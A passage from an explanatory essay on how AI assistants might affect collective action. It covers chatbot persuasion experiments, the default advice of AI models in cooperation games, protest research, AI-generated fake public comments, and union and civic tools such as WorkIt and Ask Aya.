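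An assistant might instead change whom people see as on their side. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* with 658 non-Latino white Americans, who each had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. With some participants, the chatbot emphasized an American identity they shared with Latin American immigrants, either alone or alongside the immigrants' own identity. With others it emphasized differences, and with a control group it discussed technology.

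Both versions of the shared-identity conversation made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. Neither significantly changed the number of immigrant-aid organizations to which participants gave an email address. Stated willingness to act on immigrants' behalf averaged 3.85 on a seven-point scale after the conversations that emphasized only a shared identity and 3.45 in the control group, but the overall test across all four groups was not significant. Participants also had trouble telling the two shared-identity conversations apart, so the researchers relaxed one of their rules for excluding people.

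Few participants signed up in any group, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The chatbot also had instructions to argue about identity rather than ask people to sign up, whereas the petition chatbots were designed to prompt one particular action. Similarly, an assistant might persuade experienced drivers to think of newcomers as colleagues without getting either group to attend a meeting.

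AI assistance may also weaken cooperation even when it gives no advice. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs play the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will give way. Some pairs drove remote-controlled robot cars and others drove virtual ones, with or without automatic steering assistance. Players did better with the robot cars because they communicated more and returned each other's concessions. They also did better with steering assistance, but because they had less need to coordinate and concentrated on their own interests. When players had both, the selfish effect of the assistance outweighed the cooperative effect of the robot cars.

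An assistant that finds each driver a better schedule could have a similar effect, although steering a robot car is very different from deciding whether to join a strike.

### When people think that others are using AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested whether people who don't use AI behave differently when others might be using it. In their main comparison, 161 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool played in groups of four and could not use AI. About half knew that nobody in their group could use it, while the rest knew that some members might be using it.

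Participants played two games, once each. In the public goods game, each member of a group of four has 20 tokens. A player who keeps a token gets one coin for it, while a token put into the common pool pays 0.4 coins to each member, or 1.6 coins in total. Contributing therefore earns more for the group, but each player earns more by free riding, whatever the others do.

In the weakest-link game, each player decides how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project. Each hour costs the player one coin, and everyone receives 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the player who contributes least. A player does best to put in 20 hours if all the others do, but if one player puts in nothing, everyone else's hours are wasted. The couriers in #DeclineNow faced a milder version of this problem.

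In the first game, people who thought others might be using AI gave 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 given when nobody could use it. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected effort to rise in the second game, because AI might point out that everyone earns most at 20 hours, but it fell 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Their paper gives the differences as 29% and 21% because it calculates them as percentages of the lower figures.

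Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. In the first game, they thought other people would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, and in the second they expected others to put in fewer hours. They were also asked what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Among those whose group might include AI users, 80% still gave more when others gave more, compared with 73% where nobody could use AI. But participants in groups with possible AI users matched increases in others' contributions less closely.

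The evidence that contributions fell is fairly weak. Atella-Suri and Kube tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted, and the result was barely statistically significant.

In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no comparable effect. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one scripted bot, which the researchers described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Average contributions under the two descriptions differed by about half a token out of 100, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about four tokens. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the analysis did not account for similarities between members of the same group. An effect as large as the one in Bonn, equivalent to about 11 tokens out of 100, would still probably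 have shown up.

The bot was a member of the group rather than another member's adviser, so the experiments tested somewhat different things. Players in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment also saw their group's total after every round and adjusted to it, while players in Bonn chose only once and had to guess what the others would do. If that explains the different results, suspicion about other people's assistants would do most harm before a group's first joint action, when nobody has yet seen how the others act.

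It is also unclear whether people need to know for certain that AI is involved. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which an AI took over one player's decisions. Trust and cooperation fell when the other player knew this, but not when they were unsure. In Bonn, however, the possibility of AI involvement seems to have been enough.

### What assistants recommend without special instructions

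A driver who asks a personal assistant about a planned log-off would usually get its default advice, which no campaigner or researcher has steered. To see what such advice might be in their two games, Atella-Suri and Kube posed as participants and asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast what to do, 100 times each.

In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving all 20 tokens 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no hours 81 times and all 20 hours 11 times, while Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times. These counts are enough to work out roughly what each model advised on average:

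| Game | What people chose when nobody could use AI | ChatGPT's average advice | Gemini's average advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods, tokens out of 20 | 9.5 | 1 or less | About 11 |
| Weakest link, hours out of 20 | 12.6 | Between 2 and 4 | At least 19 |

ChatGPT's advice was much less cooperative than people's own choices, and Gemini's was more cooperative, especially in the weakest-link game. In that game, the two products gave nearly opposite answers to the same question, although nobody had told them to be selfish or cooperative. Newer models may answer differently, and the exercise did not test whether people would follow the advice.

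Such differences could leave people worse off when they have different assistants and must act together. If four players all follow Gemini's usual advice in the weakest-link game, each earns 32 coins, compared with 20 if they all follow ChatGPT's. If three follow Gemini's and one follows ChatGPT's, the three earn nothing and the fourth earns 20. Gemini's advice is therefore better for a player who can count on the others, while ChatGPT's is safer for one who can't tell what they will do.

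Studies don't suggest that AI advice always makes people more selfish. Atella-Suri and Kube report that Jobu Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that advice from generative AI raised contributions in a public goods game, though human advice, which appealed more to social norms, seemed to work better. Shen and colleagues (2025) let one side consult a chatbot in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation didn't change significantly, but players without the chatbot saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm.

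These results make it hard to say that assistants in general encourage or discourage joining. In Møller and colleagues' game, groups met more than four out of five thresholds or barely two, depending on the assistant's instructions from the researchers. The gains in that game and in the petition experiments are therefore evidence about chatbots instructed to campaign. Either a union or a company that wanted its workers to hold back could build such a chatbot. For assistants without such instructions, the evidence so far suggests small average effects and large differences between products.

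Telling an assistant to put its user first wouldn't determine what it recommends either. In the public goods game, that instruction leads to free riding. In the weakest-link and flood games, the best choice for the user depends on what the other players will do. A driver considering a log-off may have some incentive to free ride and also some need to predict what other drivers will do, but an assistant with information about only that driver can't tell how many others will take part.

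Researchers could test loyal assistants with a small change to the flood game. In some groups, each assistant would have one instruction, to help its own player earn as much as possible. In other groups, each assistant would have the same instruction but also know how much the other players had pledged. If the second set of groups met many more thresholds, assistants could stay loyal to one person and still help a group succeed, as long as they knew what the others intended.

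## What happens when taking part becomes cheap

In June 2016, about 17% of a group of Hong Kong students told researchers that they would or probably would join the city's annual democracy march the following week. Only about 3% went. Saying yes in a survey takes almost no effort, while marching takes an afternoon and carried some risk of a police crackdown. If an assistant collects a thousand drivers' pledges to log off, those pledges may therefore be a much less reliable guide to how many will do it than they seem.

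*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains what employers can learn from a job applicant's education. It relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that takes enough money or effort that people without the quality in question won't bother with it. A company learns more about drivers' commitment from 500 who give up a day's pay than from 500 who sign a petition. When taking part becomes easier, more people do it, but each person's act reveals less about how much they care.

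Assistants are likely to reduce the effort needed for some acts much more than for others. In the petition experiments, for example, chatbots got many more people to sign but had little effect on how much effort people put in. Social media had already made it easier to find a protest and announce plans to attend, so research on it offers a precedent, though not direct evidence about assistants.

### Protests in Russian cities

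In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, increased turnout at the protests that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary elections. Simply comparing cities with many and few VK users would be misleading, because a city with many young graduates might have more users and more protesters.

The researchers got around this problem by using an accident of VK's early history. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and first opened it to students there, who drew in friends and relatives back home. Cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users in 2011, but the numbers sent a few years earlier or later made no difference. The researchers estimated VK's effect using only the differences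 in its use that came from where Durov's fellow students had grown up.

In the original analysis, 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. But 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates. *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reports that correcting them nearly wiped out the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use. It attributes this to the controls for each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. The corrected distances were almost perfectly correlated with each other, which makes this kind of estimate unstable. With driving distances instead, the link returned, and the effects became 4.3 points and about 18%.

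The explanation is plausible, and cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests even with the straight-line distances. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 4.3-point estimate has a margin of error from 1.6 to 11.6 points, and a simple comparison of cities gives about half a point.

VK probably made it easier for people who were already dissatisfied to act together. It doesn't seem to have turned people against the government, which if anything had more support where VK had more users. In larger cities, protests were less common when users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the fraud circulated on both. VK also affected protests only once enough people in a city used it. If the same is true of assistants, one that a thousand drivers use separately would help a protest less than one that lets them contact each other.

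### When a larger turnout keeps people at home

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the Hong Kong students. A week before the march, the researchers asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought would say yes. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of 1,234 students that 17% of participants had said yes. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

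| Student's earlier guess | Marched, among those not told the figure | Marched, among those told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 17% (873 students) | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% (361 students) | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to march than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. In Granovetter's model the opposite should happen, because a higher count can only meet more people's thresholds for joining.

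These percentages are based on small numbers, since only 37 of the students marched and the 0.9% is a single person. The rise among those who had guessed too high is stronger evidence than the fall among those who had guessed too low, which was only marginally significant.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons students might have reacted this way. The students may have been free riding, since a march that is already large enough doesn't need one more person. They also expected a larger march to be more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, going to a small march is a better way to show conviction. That would fit the finding that students who went after learning that turnout would be low had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did. The researchers warn that this march was a yearly event in a long movement, in a city that then protected basic freedoms. In a single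 attempt to bring down a dictator, people might well be more willing to go if they expected a crowd.

The Russian and Hong Kong results are compatible. VK could help people learn where and when to meet and which friends were going, while the Hong Kong experiment changed only students' beliefs about how many others would take part. An assistant could both help people coordinate and change their beliefs about turnout. Showing drivers a rising count of pledges might get more of them to join a log-off, which achieves little unless many take part. For a public hearing, though, a rising count might persuade some drivers that enough people will attend without them.

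### Crowds that nobody can speak for

In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued that Olson's free-rider problem matters less when taking part means sharing something personal online. A person who posts a photo and a story under the slogan "We are the 99%" may enjoy doing it, and friends can easily pass the post on or add their own. Participants don't need to join an organization or agree on a common programme. Bennett and Segerberg called this connective action, to distinguish it from the kind of collective action that unions and parties organize.

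Organizations can still have a role when taking part becomes easy. In 2009 Put People First, a coalition of more than 160 groups, drew about 35,000 people to a march in London before a G20 summit. Its website invited visitors to send G20 leaders a message in their own words. Spain's *indignados* and the Occupy protests, both in 2011, relied more on online networks and kept established organizations at a distance.

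Assistants suit connective action because each can turn its user's complaint into a different letter or post. But a company can't grant a thousand different requests, so somebody still has to choose among them.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that movements that grow very fast online often lack any accepted way to make decisions. In Egypt in 2011, after 18 days of protest in Cairo's Tahrir Square, the military announced that President Hosni Mubarak had resigned and that it was taking over. Many experienced activists feared a return to full military rule, but the crowd had no way to negotiate with the generals or decide together how to respond. Each person could only stay or leave, and most left within days.

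The government had earlier invited Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page had helped start the protests, to the presidential palace. Tufekci points out that Ghonim could not have made a deal even if he had wanted to, because nobody had given him the authority. That protected the movement from being bought off. But over the next two years, activists kept trying to reoccupy the square, with smaller crowds and worse results. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze, in which a movement can only repeat the tactic that first brought it together.

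In *Book Review*, Schneier recounts Tufekci's comparison of the internet to the Sherpas who carry supplies and lay ropes on Mount Everest, which lets climbers with little experience get high enough to be in serious danger. Before the internet, movements had to build more experience as they grew. The March on Washington in 1963 took dozens of volunteers months to prepare, and anyone who saw the crowd could infer that its organizers could do other things too. In a passage that A Working Library quotes in *Tactical freeze*, Tufekci writes that today's movements form so easily that they often fail to signal a capacity that would threaten those in power.

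Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018) is a largely admiring review of Tufekci's book, but it objects that she concentrates on rallies and occupations rather than strikes and boycotts, which attract less media coverage and can be more powerful. This is a good objection in the case of workers. A rally matters mainly for what it suggests its organizers might do next, but if a city's drivers stop work for a day, a ride-hailing company loses money no matter how they were brought together, though the drivers would still need someone to settle the dispute.

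The review also suggests that crowds could let randomly chosen juries of participants make decisions. Ten thousand people can't reach consensus the way ten can, and a jury is harder for the loudest people to dominate. But organizers would have to set up the procedure and participants would need some practice with it before the crowd assembled.

Tufekci herself gives some exceptions. Groups from the protest movements in Greece and Spain turned to elections through the parties Syriza and Podemos, and many Occupy protesters later worked for Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. She also stresses that many activists rejected leaders on principle. Occupy's participants resisted even a council of delegates from its working groups. Technology made leaderless protest possible but did not require it. Her main cases are large, fast protests, so they can't show how often slowly built movements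 fail in the same way.

An easy first step can also lead to lasting involvement. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) indirectly paid a random group of Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political views had not changed. In the 2021 published version, the effect appeared only when enough of a student's classmates had received the same offer. That suggests the students kept going because of the people they went with. An assistant that sends drivers to a meeting with friends may therefore get more lasting results than one that sends them one at a time.

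Laws can also provide a negotiator. Under California's new system, drivers who only signed a card now have a union entitled to bargain for them, but they might not strike if it asked them to.

### Fake comments before and after good AI

Letters and public comments are even easier to multiply than crowds. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York attorney general's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

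Fake comments supported both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal. The campaign had hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up people's agreement instead. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. Three of the marketing firms later paid more than $4 million in penalties. A 19-year-old college student submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

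Much of this was crude. The data scientist Jeff Kao showed in 2017 that more than a million comments for repeal came from one template with interchangeable phrases. After setting aside duplicates and templated comments, he estimated that over 99% of the rest were in favor of keeping the rules. At the time, an original comment was fairly good evidence that a person had written it.

Language models soon weakened that evidence. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* reports that these made up more than half of the comments received. People asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew the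 fake comments.

For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,100 state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the others. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with a gap of less than two percentage points. This suggests that offices were spending time on constituents who didn't exist, though a reply doesn't prove that a legislator was persuaded.

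### Real people with help and people who never wrote

More recent cases are harder to classify. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to cut pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named, at least three said they had not written the comments and knew nothing about them.

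Those three denials suggest that some names were used without permission, but not how many. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote, since some opponents of the rules turned up in person. Some of the 20,000 may well have been residents who disliked the rules and were glad to have the letter written for them.

Robert Booth's *Guardian* article *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt* (2025) describes a different kind of service. For £45, a tool called Objector searches a planning application for grounds on which a neighbour could oppose it and drafts the objection. The neighbour is a real person with an interest in the outcome, so the danger is more that the letter contains mistakes. A planning lawyer told Booth that AI-written objections had cited earlier decisions that did not exist, which officials then have to spend time checking.

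Many people already use AI to complain on their own behalf. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. A comparison of areas is weak evidence about individuals, but it fits with AI helping people who would otherwise find it hard to write to an official.

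In a 2021 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished mass comments, which many people send with similar wording, from computer-generated comments and from comments submitted under the name of someone who didn't agree to it. If a tenant describes a broken boiler to an AI assistant in Portuguese and sends the formal English letter it writes, the comment is computer-generated, but the complaint is still the tenant's. Software that detects AI writing would flag that letter but miss one that a person wrote by hand and fraudulently signed with a stranger's name.

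Some official responses have also missed this distinction. In 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required agencies to check that a human had submitted each electronic comment, but the Senate did not pass it. Such a check stops some mass automated submissions, but not a person who submits comments in other people's names. The air agency addressed that problem more directly by asking people whether they had written, although staff can contact only a sample and many people don't reply.

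Other governments have used AI to read what people send them. In 2025 the Scottish government tested Consult, a British government tool that sorts consultation responses by theme, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. A tool like this saves officials time, but it can't measure how many respondents care.

### The same 10,000 letters

Even if every letter comes from a real person who agrees with it, the same number of letters is weaker evidence of widespread agreement when letters take less effort to write. Suppose a state legislature is considering repealing a limit on rent increases, and 10,000 tenants write to object. If a letter takes an hour to write, and one in 20 of the tenants who strongly oppose the repeal writes one, there are about 200,000 strong opponents. If an assistant can produce the letter in a minute, and half of the strong opponents send one, there are only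 about 20,000.

| Tenants strongly opposed | Letters if each takes an hour | Letters if each takes a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose one in 20 strong opponents of the repeal would write to legislators if a letter took an hour, and one in two would if it took a minute. Legislators who receive 10,000 letters and know how long each took could infer 200,000 strong opponents in the first case but only 20,000 in the second. One-minute letters may also come from people who hardly care. If one in ten tenants who mildly dislike the repeal would send one, 100,000 such tenants could produce all 10,000 letters even if nobody strongly opposed the repeal.

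Legislators could adjust by expecting more letters. In this example, 100,000 one-minute letters are as good a sign of strong opposition as 10,000 one-hour letters used to be. But legislators often can't tell how long a letter took, so tenants who still spend an hour on theirs get less credit. Fixed targets are also a problem because they don't rise when signing or finding supporters becomes easier. The British government, for example, responds to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures.

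If easier letter-writing leads half of the opponents to write, legislators also hear from a wider range of them. The one in 20 who would spend an hour writing probably have more free time, and more confidence in their writing, than other tenants. A letter's content may matter more than the number of letters. American agencies have to consider the substance of comments on a proposed rule and don't treat them as votes, so a tenant's report that a landlord ignored three safety notices is useful to them whether or not AI wrote it.

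### Other ways to show support

If letters no longer impress a company, a drivers' group can offer evidence that is harder to fake or harder to produce, but each kind leaves out some people who share the grievance.

| Evidence | What it adds | Whom it can exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | Each name is a real person, counted once | People without documents, or who fear exposure |
| Membership count | People have joined a group that lasts beyond one campaign | Supporters who haven't joined |
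| Attendance | People gave up time | Night workers, carers, some disabled people, those who live far away |
| Dues | People gave up money | Those with the lowest pay |
| Strike vote | Members say they will give up pay | Non-members, and members the union can't reach |

Identity checks keep out invented people, but not real people who care very little. They can also endanger people who need to stay anonymous. According to Waging Nonviolence, Facebook closed Ghonim's page before the Egyptian uprising because he had run it under a false name, and the page returned only when a sympathizer abroad took the risk of putting her own name to it. A driver who expects to lose work for signing has a similar reason to stay anonymous.

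A trusted third party can reduce that risk. California's labor board can compare signed union cards with the companies' lists of drivers and announce only whether the union has enough of them. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more general version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer would confirm once that someone is a real person, and that person could then prove it online without giving a name. People who lack the proof the issuer requires would still be shut out.

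The easier a group is to join, the less its membership shows about commitment. A group that anyone can join with a click may have 20,000 members of whom 200 would come to a meeting, so attendance and dues are better evidence. But the same dues are a bigger sacrifice for some members than for others. Dues of $50 represent five to eight hours' work for a driver who nets between $6 and $10 an hour, and perhaps ten minutes' for a well-paid lawyer. A company that sees few drivers paying dues may therefore mistake poverty for a lack of commitment. Dues set as a percentage of earnings would be fairer, though the poorest drivers might still need an exemption. A wealthy backer could also pay other people's dues, so a group that uses dues as evidence of commitment has to show who paid them.

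A strike vote gives a company the best indication of how many workers would stop work. A vote to strike is still only a promise, like the Hong Kong students' plans, but an independently counted secret ballot lets workers answer without being identified, and the turnout is also evidence. Britain's Trade Union Act 2016 required a turnout of at least half the eligible members in a strike ballot. A union could meet that requirement and win with the votes of little more than a quarter of those members, but an employer would take 80% support more seriously. A poor result can therefore hurt the union, so it may prefer not to hold a vote it isn't sure of winning.

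Assistants could make some of these acts easier too. If drivers let their assistants pay small dues automatically and vote according to a standing instruction, a company would have reason to give both less weight. It would find it harder to dismiss drivers stopping work for a day, but those with no savings might be unable to join in, however strongly they felt.

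## AI tools in the hands of unions and civic groups

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied two environmental groups that wanted supporters to write to newspapers. One offered a template, so a supporter only had to add a name and pick a local paper from a list. The other paired each volunteer with someone else in the community to write a letter together. In *Organizing for Leadership* (Scholars Strategy Network, 2021), Han explains that the second group wanted volunteers to get to know each other because those relationships keep people involved. An AI assistant could write a better letter than the template just as quickly, but it wouldn't give the volunteer a chance to meet anyone.

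### Mobilizing and organizing

Han calls the first group's approach mobilizing and the second's organizing. Mobilizing gets as many people as possible to act, usually by making the act easy. Organizing also tries to change what people want to do and can do, so that someone who comes in to stuff envelopes for an hour may end up leading a team.

*How Organizations Develop Activists* (Han, 2014) compares pairs of local chapters within two national organizations that worked on health and the environment. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities, but one was better at getting people involved. The most successful chapters combined mobilizing with organizing. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of a chapter's methods from that of the people who ran it, but Han's field experiments support the same conclusion. Han told Good Authority that people were more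 likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organization responded to their goals and invited them to open up.

In Current Affairs' *Jane McAlevey on How To Organize for Power* (2019), the labor organizer Jane McAlevey makes a slightly different distinction, describing mobilizing as turning out people who already agree and organizing as winning over people who don't, including some who dislike the union. By that definition, the chatbots in the petition experiments seem mainly to have mobilized people. McAlevey thought movements needed both, but in a passage reprinted in the Agricultural Justice Project's *Advocacy, Mobilizing, & Organizing*, she complained that professional staff too often directed the same dedicated activists from one rally to the next.

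### A drive among 1,000 nurses

McAlevey's usual example was a hospital with 1,000 nurses. Organizers there start by mapping the workplace, which means listing every nurse by unit and shift so that they know what share they have reached. An assistant can merge old rosters, remove duplicates and find gaps, such as a unit with no names listed for the night shift. But a roster doesn't show which nurses respect each other. Organizers find that out by asking, and a nurse who is afraid of management will tell only someone she trusts.

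PCS, a British civil service union, worked with the TUC on a chatbot that lets union representatives practice one-to-one conversations. It plays a coworker who hasn't joined, then gives the representative feedback. TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* reports that nine representatives tried it and all saw some value in it. One said it would help someone with "social hurdles to get over" after the training course had ended. This is the TUC's own account, and the test didn't measure whether anyone recruited more members. But practice is a sensible use for an assistant because a clumsy answer does no harm. Real organizing often involves harder conversations. Because the enthusiastic nurses didn't need persuading, McAlevey looked in the hospital car park for the one who had thrown a piece of paper at the organizers the week before.

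That nurse often turned out to be a leader, meaning that others on her shift went to her for help. An assistant that analyzed the union's group chat would probably pick out whoever posted most, and the most trusted nurse might not be in the chat at all. For *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026), Reiber, Chator and colleagues interviewed 17 American union members about the messaging apps their unions use. One worried that people who never download the app, or aren't online all the time, get left out.

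McAlevey's organizers tested support with a short petition that the hospital's chief executive would see. Workers had to carry it from person to person, without computers or social media, because it also tested whether the organizers had picked the right leaders. The first petition might take seven weeks to reach 950 of the 1,000 nurses, and the organizers aimed to cut that to three days. Teachers in Los Angeles ran eight such tests over three years before they went on strike. An assistant could message all the nurses and perhaps collect 950 signatures overnight. The union would learn that nurses will sign when software asks them, but not whether anyone on the night shift could persuade the others to walk out. The assistant would be better used to update the chart of who has signed.

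A union choosing its demands may have many survey answers to read, and an AI assistant can sort 1,000 of them, in several languages, within minutes. But the labor organizer Jane McAlevey complained to The Nation that polls had replaced organizers inside unions. A survey might show that most nurses want more staff at night, but not whether nurses on the day shift would strike for it.

For the strike vote that follows, McAlevey wanted at least 90% of the nurses to take part and at least 90% of those to vote yes, which means at least 810 yes votes from the 1,000 nurses. A 98% yes vote on a 35% turnout would represent only 343. An assistant can explain the ballot and send reminders, but nurses who need repeated reminders to vote may not be ready to lose a day's pay. The 90% thresholds are an experienced organizer's rules of thumb, drawn largely from campaigns that won, so they don't establish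 that a strike with 75% support would fail.

### WorkIt

In November 2016, OUR Walmart, a network of more than 100,000 Walmart employees that isn't formally a union, released an app called WorkIt. According to BuzzFeed News' *The Future Of Organized Labor Could Be This Artificially Intelligent Bot*, some employees said they could look up company policies at work only on a manager's computer, which made it hard to research subjects such as sick leave and sexual harassment. WorkIt used IBM's Watson AI system to answer their questions. Motherboard reported that current and former employees volunteered to look up answers and train the software, and that users could talk to each other and organize on a message board.

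Taking a complaint to an assistant can hide it from coworkers, but WorkIt avoided this problem because employees could see what others asked on its message board. The volunteers also had a reason to learn the rules and help their colleagues, which is close to what Han means by organizing. A current AI model could answer most of the same questions without the volunteers.

OUR Walmart first tested the app with 200 users, according to PYMNTS, and then relied on people to spread it. Supporters could "adopt" a store and get the app to its workers around Black Friday, Jones and Goddard wrote. Fortune (2016) reported that Walmart managers had instructions to tell staff the app was a scheme to get their personal information, although Walmart told Retail Dive that it wasn't discouraging downloads. OUR Walmart used the forum discussions in its negotiations with the company, Boing Boing (2016) reported.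 All this coverage dates from the launch, so it can't show how many users later acted together.

### Advice for people who work alone

Domestic workers have trouble finding each other because each usually works alone in a private home. The National Domestic Workers Alliance (NDWA), an American group for nannies, house cleaners and home care workers, has used chatbots to reach them since 2018. On the evening of March 13, 2020, it asked 59,159 of them whether they were worried about the coronavirus. NDWA Labs (2021) reported that 11,558 had replied by the next morning. That response, from about a fifth of those asked, is impressive, though replying to a text is one of the easiest ways to take part.

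NDWA's newer tool, Ask Aya, is closer to a personal AI assistant. It runs on Anthropic's model Claude and helps a worker understand her rights, draft a message to an employer in English or rehearse asking for a raise. Anthropic's *National Domestic Workers Alliance helps domestic workers advocate for better pay* says that 93% of testers acted on its advice and 25% negotiated a pay increase. Only 35 people tested it, so about nine got raises. Some might have got one anyway, since people who volunteer to test a pay coach may already plan to ask for one. NDWA's strategy chief, Alistair Stephenson, says in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Future of Workforce* (2026) that the results over the six-week test were markedly better than with ordinary chatbots, but he doesn't give comparison figures.

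Anthropic dates Ask Aya's launch to March 2026 and puts the number of users at about 2,200. The National Domestic Workers Alliance wants to reach 10% of the country's 2.2 million domestic workers within three years, or about 100 times that number. Membership and the tool are both free. Stephenson doesn't say what Ask Aya costs the alliance, only that keeping a technology team inside an organizing group takes real resources.

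GitLab Foundation's *How the National Domestic Workers Alliance is Using AI to Build Power* describes Leydy, a cleaner who learned from the AI assistant Ask Aya that she earned less than her state's minimum wage and practised asking for more. A raise for one cleaner doesn't directly help others. But if Ask Aya suggested similar rates to every cleaner in a town, it could give them something like the published rate that Uber drivers lost.

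NDWA's president, Ai-jen Poo, wants more than individual raises. "What we're trying to lead people to is each other," she says in Anthropic's *Building dignity-driven AI*. The test results cover pay and confidence but don't show whether any of the 35 workers met another domestic worker. NDWA deletes conversations after seven days and studies only anonymized themes, which makes such meetings harder to arrange, but it considers this worthwhile for the sake of workers' trust.

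The Workers Lab, an American nonprofit, has a chatbot that answers questions such as whether someone qualifies for overtime, and a dashboard that shows union leaders which problems are emerging and who has them (Haro, 2025, *Doing Our Part to Fuel Organizing Right Now*). If 40 warehouse workers ask about the same unpaid hours, an organizer knows whom to call. Haro runs the organization and gives no figures for users or results. Alternatively, the chatbot could ask each of the 40 whether they want to be introduced to the others.

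### Case files, contracts and landlords

Unions also use AI for paperwork. *AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026) describes how the largest local of the Utility Workers Union of America, with nearly 8,000 members, used AI to turn years of grievance files into searchable records of the dates, contract clauses, supervisors and settlements involved. The records can show that discipline has risen under one supervisor, or that a department keeps having the same safety problem. Members who thought their disputes were private could then learn that others have the same problem.

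The national union is adding AI search to its database of contracts so locals preparing to bargain can compare wages and severance terms at other employers. One of its locals is building a chatbot that answers questions from the contract. Dillon, the union's executive vice president, says these tools leave representatives more time for members but doesn't report how much.

British unions have been more tentative. The TUC's *How are unions using AI?* describes a chatbot that NASUWT, a teachers' union, tried on one of its advice pages. Teachers can call only at certain times, so the union's advisers get a rush of calls at lunch and after school. The chatbot answers routine questions using only text the union has approved, and trained staff handle casework. Officials at the workshop where the chatbot was discussed thought machine translation could help representatives approach migrant workers,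 and saw promise in using AI to write minutes and look for patterns in membership.

The TUC also asks how free, convincing advice from an ordinary assistant might affect people's reasons for joining a union. In Olson's terms, help with problems at work is one of the separate benefits that persuade people to pay dues. If workers can get much of that help on their phones, unions will have to rely more on what an assistant can't do, such as accompanying a member to a disciplinary hearing or getting coworkers to back a complaint.

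In 2024 the New York nonprofit Housing Court Answers launched Roxanne, an AI chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs. It may help an individual tenant get a repair done sooner. Who Owns What, an older site from the nonprofit JustFix, can help tenants' groups decide which other buildings to visit. It matches public records to show which other buildings a landlord probably owns, and it doesn't depend on AI.

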